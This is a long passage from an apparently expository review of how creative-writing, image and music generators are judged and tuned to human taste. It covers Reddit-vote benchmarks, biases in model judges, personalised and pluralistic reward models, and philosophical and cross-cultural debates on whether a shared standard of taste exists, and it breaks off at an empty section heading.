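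Experts may still mind awkwardness. GPT-5 was poor at finding the phrases that professional writers considered awkward, so the experts may have objected to phrases it didn't flag. They also chose between human and AI passages, while the Arena visitors chose between two AI passages.

### LitBench and the taste of Reddit

Other researchers have turned a crowd's votes into a standard for fiction. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, used r/WritingPrompts, a forum on Reddit where people post stories in response to a suggested idea and readers upvote those they like. The team paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as better, under four main rules:

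1. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes.
2. The two vote counts had to differ by at least 25%.
3. The winner had to be the later post, because earlier posts have more time to collect votes.
4. Longer stories had to win as often as shorter ones. Before this correction, the longer story won 65% of the time.

This produced 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing. The best models trained on the pairs picked the more popular story 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model without this training, did so 73% of the time.

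The votes amount to an unwritten standard for good fiction. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline. In one winner, a tyrannical queen wins over her opponents with absurd politeness. Losing stories often seemed dry or confusing, and one science-fiction story had too many characters. A quiet story in Ernaux's style might do badly by this standard, though the team didn't test that.

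Fein and colleagues say that the data reflect the consensus of Reddit's users, who are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. Those demographics describe Reddit as a whole, and the people who vote on stories in an English-language fiction forum may differ. People also upvote for social reasons, for example to encourage a writer.

Other readers' preferences matched the standard only weakly. The team generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and used a trained model to pick the best and worst of each 64. When 46 British and American crowdworkers compared these pairs, they chose the story the model rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41% of the time. The pairs should have been easy to judge, since the model's ratings put them furthest apart.

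Eleven trained annotators graded AI-written texts on a four-point scale for *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P. The top grade required "genuine creativity, stylistic flair, and deep engagement". The team removed texts with obvious errors and kept 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in which one text had a higher grade. Standard reward models chose the higher-graded text 52.7% of the time and language models acting as judges 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

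The paper also reports that reward models that reason before answering reach 81.8%, but that was one model's score in English. It scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two models of this type scored between 50% and 63%. The test didn't include the LitBench models, so it doesn't show whether a scorer that predicts Reddit votes would match these annotators' preferences.

### When a model marks the stories

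Many developers save time by having a language model judge creative writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and an open language model rate 200 stories on 11 qualities without knowing who wrote them. Half were human stories from r/WritingPrompts, and half were by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

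People rated the AI stories clearly higher on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration. The model judge rated them higher on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but the stories came from five different models, so the judge seems to favour a style they share.

The judge's creativity scores also tracked different qualities from people's. People's scores rose strongly with their scores for novelty, originality and surprise, while the model's rose most with elaboration (the amount of detail) and had no link with surprise. Part of this difference may be because the human stories also averaged 4.90 for creativity, which left almost no variation to analyse. Still, a developer who filtered stories with this judge would probably get more detailed stories, but not more surprising ones.

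Post-training might be to blame for such preferences, since it makes a model's own writing more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this in September 2026 with two small open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They compared each base model with its later versions, which had learned from example answers and then from pairs of answers ranked by preference. Each version wrote stories and also judged stories by the other family. To measure how predictable a story was, they calculated how surprising another model found each word or part of a word:

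surprise = −(1/N) Σ ln P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

A token is a word or part of one, N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the other model gave to the token that came next. A lower score means a more predictable story.

Post-training made the stories 7% to 9% less surprising for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less surprising for Zephyr, but it barely changed these models' preferences as judges. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked the models which of two stories was better, their best estimate was that no post-trained version's preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point, though the data allow for growth of about five points for the most unequal pairs.

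The wording of the question mattered far more. A basic check paired stories with copies whose words were in random order. The table shows how often each judge preferred the intact story.

| Judge | "More creative" | "Better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base model | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after example answers | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after ranked pairs | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final version | 48% | 98% |
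| Zephyr, base model | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after example answers | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after ranked pairs (final) | 40% | 98% |

Every trained version failed when the question used the word "creative". Most tended to answer "A" whichever story came first. The first trained version of Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, and Nik Khah and Bahreini think it was selecting only for unusualness. Saakyan and colleagues' writers also had to consider whether a phrase made sense, but this model's choices apparently didn't depend on that. Larger models may not have this problem, but a developer who uses a small one to pick the "more creative" story could be rewarding incoherent text.

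A judge that prefers predictable stories isn't necessarily wrong. Nik Khah and Bahreini couldn't reliably produce pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. In one of the less predictable stories, a clock is a neon display in one sentence and a metal ball in the next. When they read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable story in six of them.

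## Methods for serving more than one taste

Generators tuned separately on the trained writers' choices and the lay readers' choices would write very differently. A developer could instead try to serve both groups with one system, which is the aim of pluralistic alignment. Researchers have built and tested several methods that adapt pictures to one person's taste. For whole aesthetic traditions, they have mostly proposed better ways to judge the output, which a developer would still have to use to improve a generator.

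### Three kinds of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined three ways for a model to be pluralistic. They had chatbots in mind but expected the definitions to apply to images and audio too.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers instead of choosing one. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable. Asked for a song, such a model might return a pop ballad, a bhangra track and a klezmer tune. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small language model to produce the range of answers by itself, whereas an earlier system merged the answers of several models.

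A steerable model follows a chosen standard faithfully, so a user who asks for bhangra gets bhangra that a bhangra audience would accept. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steering, in which the standard is one user's taste.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population would. If 10% of that population would choose klezmer, the model chooses klezmer for one request in ten, regardless of who is asking.

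Applying each definition requires a decision. To find the reasonable answers, Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and requiring a minimum level of support, but a high minimum would exclude a tradition with few followers. Steering requires a list of standards the model will follow, and standards that are too broad ("Indian music") may produce stereotypes. Matching a population requires choosing one, and the right choice isn't obvious for a chatbot with users all over the world. For many open-ended requests, nobody has data on how often people would give each answer.

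Ordinary post-training seems to make models worse at matching a population. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with those of people in several countries, using a distance that is 0 when the two distributions of answers are identical. For Google's Gemma and Japanese respondents, the distance was 0.33 before post-training and 0.51 after. The questions were about opinions, not art, but the result resembles the earlier example, in which an option with 59% of the votes made up 97% of the output after tuning.

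### The 70/30 example with separate rewards

In that example, the majority (70% of raters) chose style A over style B 80% of the time, and the minority 10% of the time. If the developer fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each group, the gaps in reward between A and B are:

majority: ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ +1.39

minority: ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.20

With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds for A and B, tuning on the first reward gives odds of about a million to one in favour of A, and tuning on the second gives more than three billion to one in favour of B. Each group therefore gets its own style practically every time. The table compares this with the other methods.

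| Method | What a user gets | What the developer needs to know | Requests that get the user's group its favourite style |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward | A 97% of the time | The pooled votes | 69% |
| A range of answers | One picture in each style | Which styles to offer | 100%, with an extra picture each time |
| Steering | Their own group's style | Which group each user belongs to | 100%, if the grouping is right |
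| Matching the population | A 70% of the time, B 30% | How many people favour each style | 58% |

Matching the population satisfies 58% of requests (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), fewer than the pooled reward does, because it often gives B to people who want A. But the minority who want B get it 30% of the time instead of 3%. Matching is also more useful when a generator returns several pictures at once. In a set of four, the chance of at least one B is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with about 10% under the pooled reward.

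Steering depends on knowing which group a user belongs to. If the system misidentifies people in both groups equally often, it has to identify more than 69% of them correctly to satisfy more requests than the pooled reward does. Users can solve this problem by naming a style, but the default is meant for users who don't name one.

### A reward model with the user as an input

A user-conditioned reward model takes information about the user as well as the prompt and the picture, so it can score the same picture high for one person and low for another. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) built one called PAMELA in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*.

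The researchers first collected about 70,000 ratings from some 200 people, who scored 5,077 pictures made by the generators Flux 2 and Nano Banana. The pictures ranged from painted still lifes to food photography. Fifteen people rated each picture on a slider from "bad" to "excellent", which makes it possible to see how much tastes differ on the same picture. Most datasets used to train image reward models have only one or two judgements per picture.

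PAMELA predicts a rating in four steps:

1. An existing model, SigLIP2, turns the picture and the prompt into embeddings.
2. A text model does the same for two short descriptions, one of the picture (its content, style and emotion) and one of the user (details such as age, gender, education and experience of art).
3. PAMELA adds an embedding for the individual user, a list of numbers learned from that person's ratings. It can capture tastes that demographics don't explain.
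4. A small neural network combines all of these into a predicted rating.

Maerten and colleagues trained the network to minimise the squared error between predicted and actual ratings. They used their own set of ratings and two older collections, one of artworks and one of photographs, which also record who gave each rating.

A new user has no embedding yet, so PAMELA borrows one. The person rates 15 pictures, and the system calculates a profile:

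p = Σ rᵢvᵢ / Σ rᵢ

Here vᵢ is the embedding of picture i and rᵢ is the newcomer's rating of it, so the profile is an average that leans towards the pictures they liked. PAMELA finds the five training users with the most similar profiles and blends their embeddings, weighting each by exp(similarity/0.1). A training user with a similarity of 0.9 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with 0.8. If none of the five shares the newcomer's tradition, the blend is unlikely to represent that tradition well.

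### Where users disagree

For new users, PAMELA correctly predicted which of two pictures a person would rate higher 66.3% of the time. HPSv3, which gives a picture the same score for every user, was correct 64.3% of the time, and LAION's predictor 51.1%. PAMELA was trained on ratings of this set of generated pictures and HPSv3 was not, which may explain some of PAMELA's two-point lead.

Another of the team's tests casts doubt on how much the borrowed embedding helps. Removing the user embedding while keeping the demographic description raised accuracy for new users from 70.6% to 71.9%, averaged over the three collections. The embedding did help with people whose ratings were in the training data, for whom removing it lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 71.2%.

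The hardest test used pairs of pictures on which two users had made opposite choices. A model that gives everyone the same scores must be right about one user and wrong about the other, so it gets 50%. PAMELA got 61.4% for known users and 55.2% for new ones. This is evidence of personalisation, but predictions for a new user with unusual taste are only a little better than chance.

Some of the errors are probably noise, since a person who gives two pictures almost the same score may not prefer either. When Maerten and colleagues left out such near-ties, accuracy rose to nearly 80%. But that figure includes the many pairs on which people agree, so it doesn't show that PAMELA can resolve strong disagreements.

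They also used PAMELA to steer Flux 2. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, Flux 2 made a picture from each, PAMELA scored the pictures for a particular user, and the best prompt became the starting point for another round. They did this for six people from the training data and then ran 7,650 comparisons. The ratings they fitted imply that people preferred a picture optimised for them to the original about 57% of the time, and to one optimised for somebody else about 54% of the time. Pictures optimised for somebody else also beat the original about 53% of the time, so nearly half of the improvement didn't depend on whose taste the picture was optimised for. Pictures optimised for HPSv3 lost to the original about 58% of the time.

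PAMELA can also override a request. One prompt was for giant mossy rocks floating in a sea of clouds, "inspired by surrealist art", but optimisation made the picture steadily more photographic. Maerten and colleagues present this as a strength because people dislike the "AI look", though a user who wanted surrealist art might not want a more photographic picture.

### Learning one person's weights or finding their group

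*Personalize at Test Time* describes a simpler way to represent a person. The method compresses about 500 visual attributes, such as palette, composition and mood, into 50 shared dimensions, and gives each user a weight for each one:

score for user u = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λ₅₀s₅₀

The s's describe the picture and are the same for everyone, while the λ's are weights that the system estimates for each user by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to that user's choices. Each weight is the sum of a population-wide value and a personal deviation. The fitting penalises large deviations, so the weights of a user with only a few recorded choices stay close to the average. When the user asks for a picture, the system repeatedly adjusts the generator's random starting noise so that the finished picture scores higher for that user, without changing the generator itself.

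For users with 31 to 60 recorded choices, personal weights predicted 77.1% of their other choices, while one shared set predicted 69.3%. This gain is much larger than PAMELA's, but the tests were different. The choices came from Pick-a-Pic, where people often compare several pictures for the same prompt, so the same pictures may have appeared in both the training and test pairs.

The evidence that the pictures themselves improve is weaker, because the 631 users never saw them. GPT-5.5 judged the pictures instead, using a profile of each user that it built from ten recorded choices, and chose the personalised picture over the ordinary one 63.0% of the time. Pictures made by adding a written summary of the user's taste to the prompt won 55.7% of the time, so a much simpler method achieved a fair part of the gain.

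Grouping users with similar taste should reduce the data needed from each of them. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PALATE* for portrait retouching at Meitu, a Chinese photo-editing company. Twenty-five volunteers, divided among five preset aesthetic styles, ranked three professional retouchings of each of 1,000 portraits. PALATE scores a picture by adding a part shared by everyone, a part for the user's group and a small personal correction.

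The shared part alone predicted 71.8% of new users' choices. Adding the correct group raised this to 72.8%, and adding the wrong group lowered it to 69.9%. The wrong group lowers accuracy nearly twice as much as the right one raises it, so a system that can't identify the group about two times in three would predict better by ignoring groups. The personal correction added only 0.1 points, even after 50 rankings from each user. PickScore reached 58.1%, so most of PALATE's advantage over it came from learning what people in general like in a retouched portrait.

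These results cover only six new users and small changes to the same photograph. People's tastes may also differ much less in retouching than in, say, ink wash and oils, where knowing a user's group could matter far more.

### When past choices limit later ones

Personal rewards can narrow one person's output just as a pooled reward narrows everyone's. Suppose a user picks ink wash over oils 60% of the time. Tuning on that person's reward with β = 0.1 would give them ink wash 98% of the time. If the system keeps learning from their choices, most of those choices will then be between ink washes and will provide little evidence that they also like oils. *Personalize at Test Time* warns that personalised generation may reinforce biased preferences, and that stored preferences can reveal sensitive information.

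A developer could reduce the problem by keeping one picture in each set outside the user's profile, which combines personalisation with a range of answers. Users could also correct a profile if they could read it. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025), written independently of Krea 2, describes a model that infers a person's criteria from a few past choices and writes them out in words before scoring a picture. The model is meant for evaluating and improving pictures, but users could also read the criteria and correct them, for example by explaining that they chose the dark pictures for the subject and not for the lighting.

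### From personal taste to a tradition's standard

A listener new to Hindustani music might prefer a raga with piano chords underneath. A personal reward model would learn to score the chords highly, while a trained vocalist would object that they obscure the melody. Both reactions are reasonable, but only the vocalist's is informed by the tradition's standard. The listener's own taste is the right guide for a request like "a raga I'd like", but someone preparing for a lesson wants the vocalist's judgement. Even thousands of personal profiles wouldn't supply that judgement if few of the users had studied the music.

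One way to obtain it is to ask practitioners, using criteria from their own art. *Oral Tradition-Encoded NanyinHGNN* (2025) describes a generator for Nanyin, a form of chamber music from southern Fujian in China. Five expert performers and researchers rated two samples without knowing which version of the system had produced them. They scored *nianzhi* (a plucking technique), coordination among the four instruments, ornaments, and the melodic shape and phrasing typical of the genre. For ornaments, the version that started from seed material averaged 4.3 out of 5, and the version without it averaged 2.9. SongEval's criteria of hooks and clear sections couldn't have revealed that weakness. Five raters and two samples are too few to rank generators, though they are enough to find a fault.

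Practitioners can also help write the criteria, not just score the results. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, held hour-long online workshops with blind and partially sighted people in the UK and with current and former residents of two Indian states, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants described how pictures should and shouldn't show objects they knew well, such as a guide cane, Kerala's white and gold kasavu sari, and the mridangam, a South Indian drum. The researchers turned these descriptions into rubrics and explored whether a model could apply them to new pictures. Bhagat and colleagues, who studied stories about India, also began with community members, working with them to define the types of error that expert annotators then looked for on a larger scale.

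Separating these steps lets a drummer decide what matters in a picture of a drum without knowing how to program. But turning the rubric into an automatic score can lose what the drummer meant, and Johnson and colleagues report several limitations of model judges. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), developed with South Asian communities, argues that common methods can check a picture's visible contents but may miss their social meaning. For example, an evaluator using a rubric could confirm that a sari has a gold border but overlook that it is wrong for the occasion.

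### Who speaks for a tradition

The choice of practitioners for a panel can determine the result. Hindustani singers belong to *gharanas*, lineages of teachers and pupils with their own styles, so a panel from one gharana might mark down phrasing that another teaches. Reformers and purists within a tradition would also choose different panels.

People from the same culture don't always agree. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) studied social situations in which a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference. Participants in five countries agreed least when judging situations set in their own culture. Outsiders may agree more because they know only the best-known version of a norm. The study wasn't about art, but a panel of outsiders could similarly agree about a musical tradition and give a developer false confidence in their judgment.

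Johnson and colleagues avoid part of the problem by treating participants as experts in their own experience, not as representatives of everyone in Kerala. A developer could do the same by naming the panel's training and lineage and reporting its score as that panel's judgement. The developer would still choose the panel, but critics would have something specific to dispute.

### Separate scores and the danger of compromise

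Sorensen and colleagues also recommend multi-objective benchmarks, in which developers report a separate score for each standard. One model counts as better than another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Anyone who wants a single ranking can combine the scores but must publish the formula. A song generator, for example, could have separate scores from pop listeners, jazz musicians and Hindustani vocalists, and a jazz school could use only the jazz musicians' scores.

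Taylor and colleagues make a related proposal for pictures. They want measures of particular styles, such as photorealism, instead of scores presented as measures of beauty in general. AVA's 14 labels for photographic styles are an early example. But they doubt companies will be keen, because a company that wants to advertise the best model has little reason to publish scores showing that its model is best only for certain styles.

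Another proposal, the jury-pluralistic benchmark, models each judge separately and then combines their scores with an explicit rule. One family of rules is:

w = ((1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here jᵢ is one judge's score, n is the number of judges, and α sets how much the rule favours the least satisfied judges. At α = 0 the result is the ordinary average, and at α = 1 the geometric mean replaces the formula. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest score on the jury.

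Favouring the least satisfied people can reward bland art. Suppose seven judges give a woodcut 9 and three give it 2, while all ten give a soft portrait 6. The woodcut has the higher average, 6.9 to 6.0. At α = 1 the portrait wins, 6.0 to 5.7, and if only the lowest score counts, it wins 6 to 2. The fairness rule then produces the compromise Krea complained about. If the three judges who disliked the woodcut would give an ink painting 9, it is better to make both the woodcut and the ink painting. A rule for choosing one shared output is useful for a mural that everyone has to look at, but most generated pictures are for one person.

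Developers who steer a model towards several traditions also need to check that the results remain distinct. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) proposes scoring a language model both on how well it imitates each cultural group's questionnaire answers and on how much its answers differ between groups. A music generator could make ghazals and soukous that their listeners like better but still give both the same drum sound, and only the second kind of score would reveal this.

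### Keeping disagreement in the data

Developers usually reduce several ratings to a majority vote or an average before training. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues instead tested training on every individual rating. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses for toxicity and other qualities, and the raters disagreed about 85% of the responses. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than training on majority votes.

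This supports keeping the ratings, but it may not carry over to art. Keeping every rating also gives the model more training examples, which could explain some of the gain. Nearly everyone wants less toxicity, so better data should help a model move in an agreed direction, but there is no agreed direction for Fauvist colours. A single model trained on all the ratings would still have one default for everybody, unless it also took the user or the tradition as an input.

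Reporting disagreement among raters is useful even if the training method doesn't change. Publishing the spread of scores, broken down by group where raters agree to share their group, would let a museum or an illustrator find divisive pictures that a filter would otherwise remove.

### Tests across people and tests across cultures

Methods that have changed a generator's output have been tested mainly on individuals. Most studies that compared cultures either went no further than evaluation or weren't about art.

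| Proposal | Participants | Differences tested |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA | About 200 raters | Individuals, with some steering by age group |
| *Personalize at Test Time* | 631 users of one web app | Individuals |
| PALATE | 25 volunteers | Individuals and five preset styles |
| Nanyin evaluation | Five experts | One tradition |
| Community-informed rubrics | Two Indian states and blind people in the UK | Communities, for the content of pictures |
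| Keeping every rating | 1,095 people in two countries | Demographic groups, for chatbot responses |

PAMELA recorded nationality, but its demographic experiment compared ages. Pictures steered towards younger users had more saturated colours, which suggests that a scorer trained mostly on young raters could end up measuring their taste instead of quality. The result also shows the risk of steering by demographics, since a 20-year-old who loves muted watercolours would get brighter ones.

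A test across traditions could use the same tools. Ghazal singers and soukous guitarists could rate generated songs in their own genres, and a developer could tune a model separately on a reward based on each group's ratings. Other musicians from both traditions could then judge the results. Adding a panel of pop listeners would show whether the songs had improved by each tradition's standards or just become more pleasant to outsiders.

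### Inclusion without consent

Tuning can't add a style that was missing from the training data, so serving more traditions will often require training on more of their work. The easiest way to get that work is to copy it from the web.

Taylor and colleagues warn against treating this as a simple benefit. The independent artists and photographers whose pictures fill much of LAION's high-scoring subset now compete with generators those pictures helped to build, and some have lost work as a result. Living musicians in a small tradition could fare worse, because a few hundred recordings might be most of what they have to sell. Some communities also restrict who may copy sacred songs or designs, and a generator that imitates the designs accurately would harm them more than one that can't.

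Developers could license recordings, pay practitioners for their judgements as well as their works, and let a community refuse the use of its work. This again raises the question of who can speak for a community, since a record label may own recordings whose performers would object, and one singer can't give permission for everyone who sings the same repertoire. Refusals would also leave some gaps in what a generator can do. A user who asks for a restricted design should then get an explanation, not an imitation in the default style.

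## Is there a shared standard of taste, and should generators follow it?

A developer who asks Hindustani vocalists to judge a generated raga assumes that some people judge ragas better than others do. Philosophers have long disputed that assumption. In this dispute, it is easy to confuse the factual question of whether people share a standard of taste underneath their disagreements with the normative question of which standard a generator should follow. Answering the first doesn't settle the second, just as the fact that nearly everyone likes sugar doesn't mean a cook should put it in everything.

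### Hume's qualified critics

The best-known argument for a shared standard is in *Of the Standard of Taste*, a 1757 essay by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume observes that people agree about art mainly in their choice of words. Everyone praises elegance and condemns affectation, because the words themselves express praise and blame, but critics disagree when they judge particular works. People agree with OpenAI's call for "delightful surprise" in the same way, because "delightful" is already a word of praise.

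Hume held that beauty is a feeling in the observer, not a quality of the object, but he still thought some judgements absurd. He compared ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton to thinking a molehill as high as Tenerife. He explained how such judgements could be wrong by supposing that human minds are built alike, so that certain qualities naturally please and others displease. Illness, haste or inexperience can interfere with this response, as a fever spoils the sense of taste.

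Hume looked for critics whose judgment was subject to as little interference as possible. They need good sense, delicacy (the ability to notice small ingredients), practice in the art, experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He defined the standard of taste as their "joint verdict."

Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine. Both say it is good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong at the bottom.

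The key proves that the men could detect leather and iron, but not that either makes wine worse. Many whisky drinkers pay extra for a smoky taste. Hume's argument needs qualified critics to agree on what they like as well as what they notice, and the story supports only agreement on what they notice.

Qualified critics are also hard to identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains that some commentators find the theory circular, since good art is what good critics like and good critics are those who like good art. Hume can avoid the circle by choosing critics for the five qualities instead. But someone has to judge whether a critic has compared the right works or is delicate enough, which raises new questions of taste. Hume replied that these are questions of fact, which people can argue over like any others.

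Hume also accepted that in some disagreements neither side is at fault and no standard can settle the matter. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and people of every age enjoy characters who resemble those of their own country. He asked critics of foreign work to put themselves in the position of its intended audience, but he broke this rule in the same essay by remarking that the coarsest painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration. He didn't consider that the Indian might have compared many works that Hume had never seen.

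### Bourdieu's sunset

In *Distinction* (1984), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu drew on surveys from 1960s France to study how people acquire their tastes. The surveys included a question about what would make a beautiful photograph. People with more schooling were more likely to dismiss a sunset over the sea as trite, and more likely to think that cabbages or tree bark could make a beautiful photograph.

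Bourdieu calls taste a "sense of one's place". People learn which music, food and pictures suit someone in their position, and what others will infer about them from their choices. They mostly do this without calculation, so a professor who prefers the photograph of cabbages really does enjoy it.

This complicates Hume's account, because practice and comparison take time, money and usually schooling. His qualified critics will tend to come from one part of society, and their joint verdict may reflect what that group has in common. This may also explain why trained writers and lay readers choose different prose. Liking difficult or plain work distinguishes a person from most people in a way that liking a popular subject, such as sunsets, can't.

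But the origin of an ability doesn't show that the ability is unreal. A vocalist whose parents could afford lessons still hears a wrong note that an untrained listener misses. Bourdieu's account does more to undermine claims about which of two competent performances is better, where no independent fact can settle the question. Researchers could test how much experts' preferences depend on status by telling half of them that a work is popular with the general public. If those experts rated the same work lower than the others did, social position would explain part of their verdict.

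### What listeners in the Amazon hear and what they like

Experiments can partly test Hume's claim that human minds are built alike, though people who share radio stations and films may agree only because of that exposure. Researchers therefore look for groups with little access to Western media. One is the Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon, whose musicians traditionally didn't perform together, so the group had little experience of harmony.

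In a 2016 study, Josh McDermott and colleagues asked four groups to rate how pleasant various sounds were: the Tsimane' of Bolivia, residents of a Bolivian town, residents of a Bolivian city, and Americans. Western musicians class some chords as consonant, or smooth and stable, and others as dissonant. The Americans clearly preferred the consonant chords, and the Bolivian town and city residents had a weaker preference for them. The Tsimane' rated both kinds as equally pleasant. Their ratings of familiar sounds resembled the Americans', so they had understood the task.

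Consonance has at least two ingredients, and separating them makes the result easier to understand. One is interference. When notes of 440 and 466 Hz, which are adjacent on the piano, sound together, they beat 26 times a second, the difference between their frequencies, and listeners hear this as roughness. The other is harmonicity, or how well notes fit the overtones of a single sound. Notes of 400, 500 and 600 Hz form a major chord, and all three are multiples of 100 Hz, so they fit the overtones of a 100 Hz sound. The table follows the review *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition*.

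| | Western listeners | Tsimane' listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike interference | Yes | Yes |
| Can hear harmonicity | Yes | Yes |
| Prefer harmonicity | Yes | No |

A follow-up, *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations*, measured how often people mistake two simultaneous notes for one. Both Westerners and the Tsimane' did so more often when the notes' frequencies formed simple ratios. The Tsimane' were sensitive to these ratios, much as Hume's wine taster was to the leather, but they liked those pairs no better than others.

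Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. According to the same review, Japanese listeners' judgements of consonance closely resemble Western ones, but Indian listeners' don't. Japanese schools have taught Western music since the 19th century, so the similarity could reflect exposure as easily as biology. *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* notes that other researchers have challenged how far the Tsimane' result generalises, and that differences between cultures don't rule out a shared biological basis. People may share an automatic reaction but learn how to interpret it. *Culture influences conscious appraisal of, but not automatic aversion to, acoustically rough musical intervals* reports that pattern for roughness. A rating form would mainly capture conscious appraisal, the part that culture affects.

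The perception of rhythm is also partly shared and partly local. In 2024 Nori Jacoby and colleagues published tests of 39 groups in 15 countries. Participants heard a random repeating rhythm and tapped it back, and their own tapping became the next rhythm they heard. After several rounds, the rhythms drifted towards patterns the person's mind favoured. In every group, the intervals in these patterns formed simple whole-number ratios, such as 1:1:2. But the groups favoured different ratios, often ones common in their local music.

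Colour preferences may be less widely shared. In 2013 the psychologists Chloe Taylor, Alexandra Clifford and Anna Franklin compared British adults with Himba adults in rural Namibia. The two groups' preferences had little in common, and no single model could explain both. The Himba showed none of the patterns that earlier researchers had called universal. This study and the rhythm experiment used simple materials, not finished works, so neither shows whether practised critics from different cultures would agree about a painting or a song.

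### What partial universals would support

These findings suggest that people everywhere perceive much the same things but agree less about what they like. If so, developers can assume that listeners notice roughness when designing a measure of audio quality, and that listeners sort rhythms into a few simple categories when designing a music generator. They also have a reason to make a generator avoid harsh intervals when a user asks only for "a lullaby", whoever the user is.

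What listeners share wouldn't justify treating the usual ratios of pop as the correct ones, because the weight given to each ratio varies. It also wouldn't support a single score for songs. All spoken languages use vowels and consonants, but that doesn't help rank a ghazal against a sonnet. Even the shared dislike of roughness is only a tendency. Heavy metal depends on distortion, so listeners who ask for metal are asking for roughness as well.

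The Tsimane' result doesn't refute Hume outright, because he could say that the Tsimane' lack practice with chords and would come to prefer consonance once they had it. Bolivian city-dwellers fall between the Tsimane' and the Americans, which fits that explanation but fits equally well if exposure merely makes people like what they are used to. An experiment could separate the two by testing whether practice leads listeners from different traditions towards the same preferences, but none of these experiments did so.

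### Why relativism doesn't require pluralism

Even if later evidence suggested instead that people share no standard of taste at all, it wouldn't follow that generators ought to serve many tastes. Many readers would draw that conclusion, and it may still be right.

Relativism about taste is the view that no taste is more correct than any other. Hume describes a version of it, in which each mind perceives a different beauty and therefore "every individual ought to acquiesce in his own sentiment" without trying to regulate anyone else's. The word "ought" arrives without an argument. Written out in full, the reasoning needs a second premise:

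1. No taste is more correct than any other.
2. Developers ought to give equally correct tastes equal service.
3. Developers therefore ought to serve many tastes.

The second premise is about fairness, and a relativist about taste can reject it. Krea could reply that its house style is as correct as any other, so it may as well produce the pictures it likes. Another company could reply that if no taste is better than another, the sensible default is the one most people prefer. Anyone who is also a relativist about fairness has to admit that the premise binds only people who already accept it.

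A pluralist about taste doesn't have to be a relativist. Someone who believes in objective merit can also think that it comes in many kinds and that nobody yet knows which critics to trust. Hume himself thought it a mistake to approve of one style and condemn all the rest.

The case for pluralism therefore has to rest on claims about people and companies. A small studio that makes only woodcut-style pictures has no duty to offer watercolours. A company whose generator comes installed on most phones has a much stronger duty to people who want other styles, because they have fewer alternatives and because its defaults can change what everyone gets used to seeing.

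### Following the average

The case for following average taste is strongest for defaults, since most people will be happiest with what most people like. A company that departed from popular taste because it thought it knew better would be using its customers to promote its own preferences. Average taste is also easy to check, whereas people can argue indefinitely about who counts as a good critic.

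Emanuele Arielli, a philosopher of art, doubts that people want the average for long. *Made by and for humans?* (Arielli, 2024) argues that aesthetic judgement has no single "ground truth", the engineering term for the reference answers used to check a model. A person's taste changes over time, and a pleasant pattern can become dull once it is predictable. Whether someone finds a sunset beautiful or kitsch also depends partly on which people they want to distinguish themselves from, much as Bourdieu argued. Arielli thinks a generator built on average preferences risks producing "artificial kitsch".

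A defender of average ratings could accept much of this and change how preferences are measured. Hume wanted critics to return to a work more than once, because florid beauty pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. CMI-Pref's raters usually heard only a few seconds of each music clip. Developers could ask raters which picture they would still want on the wall after a month, and the average answer might be different. That would address the problem of fading pleasure, but the average would still leave out minority tastes.

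### When the score replaces the taste

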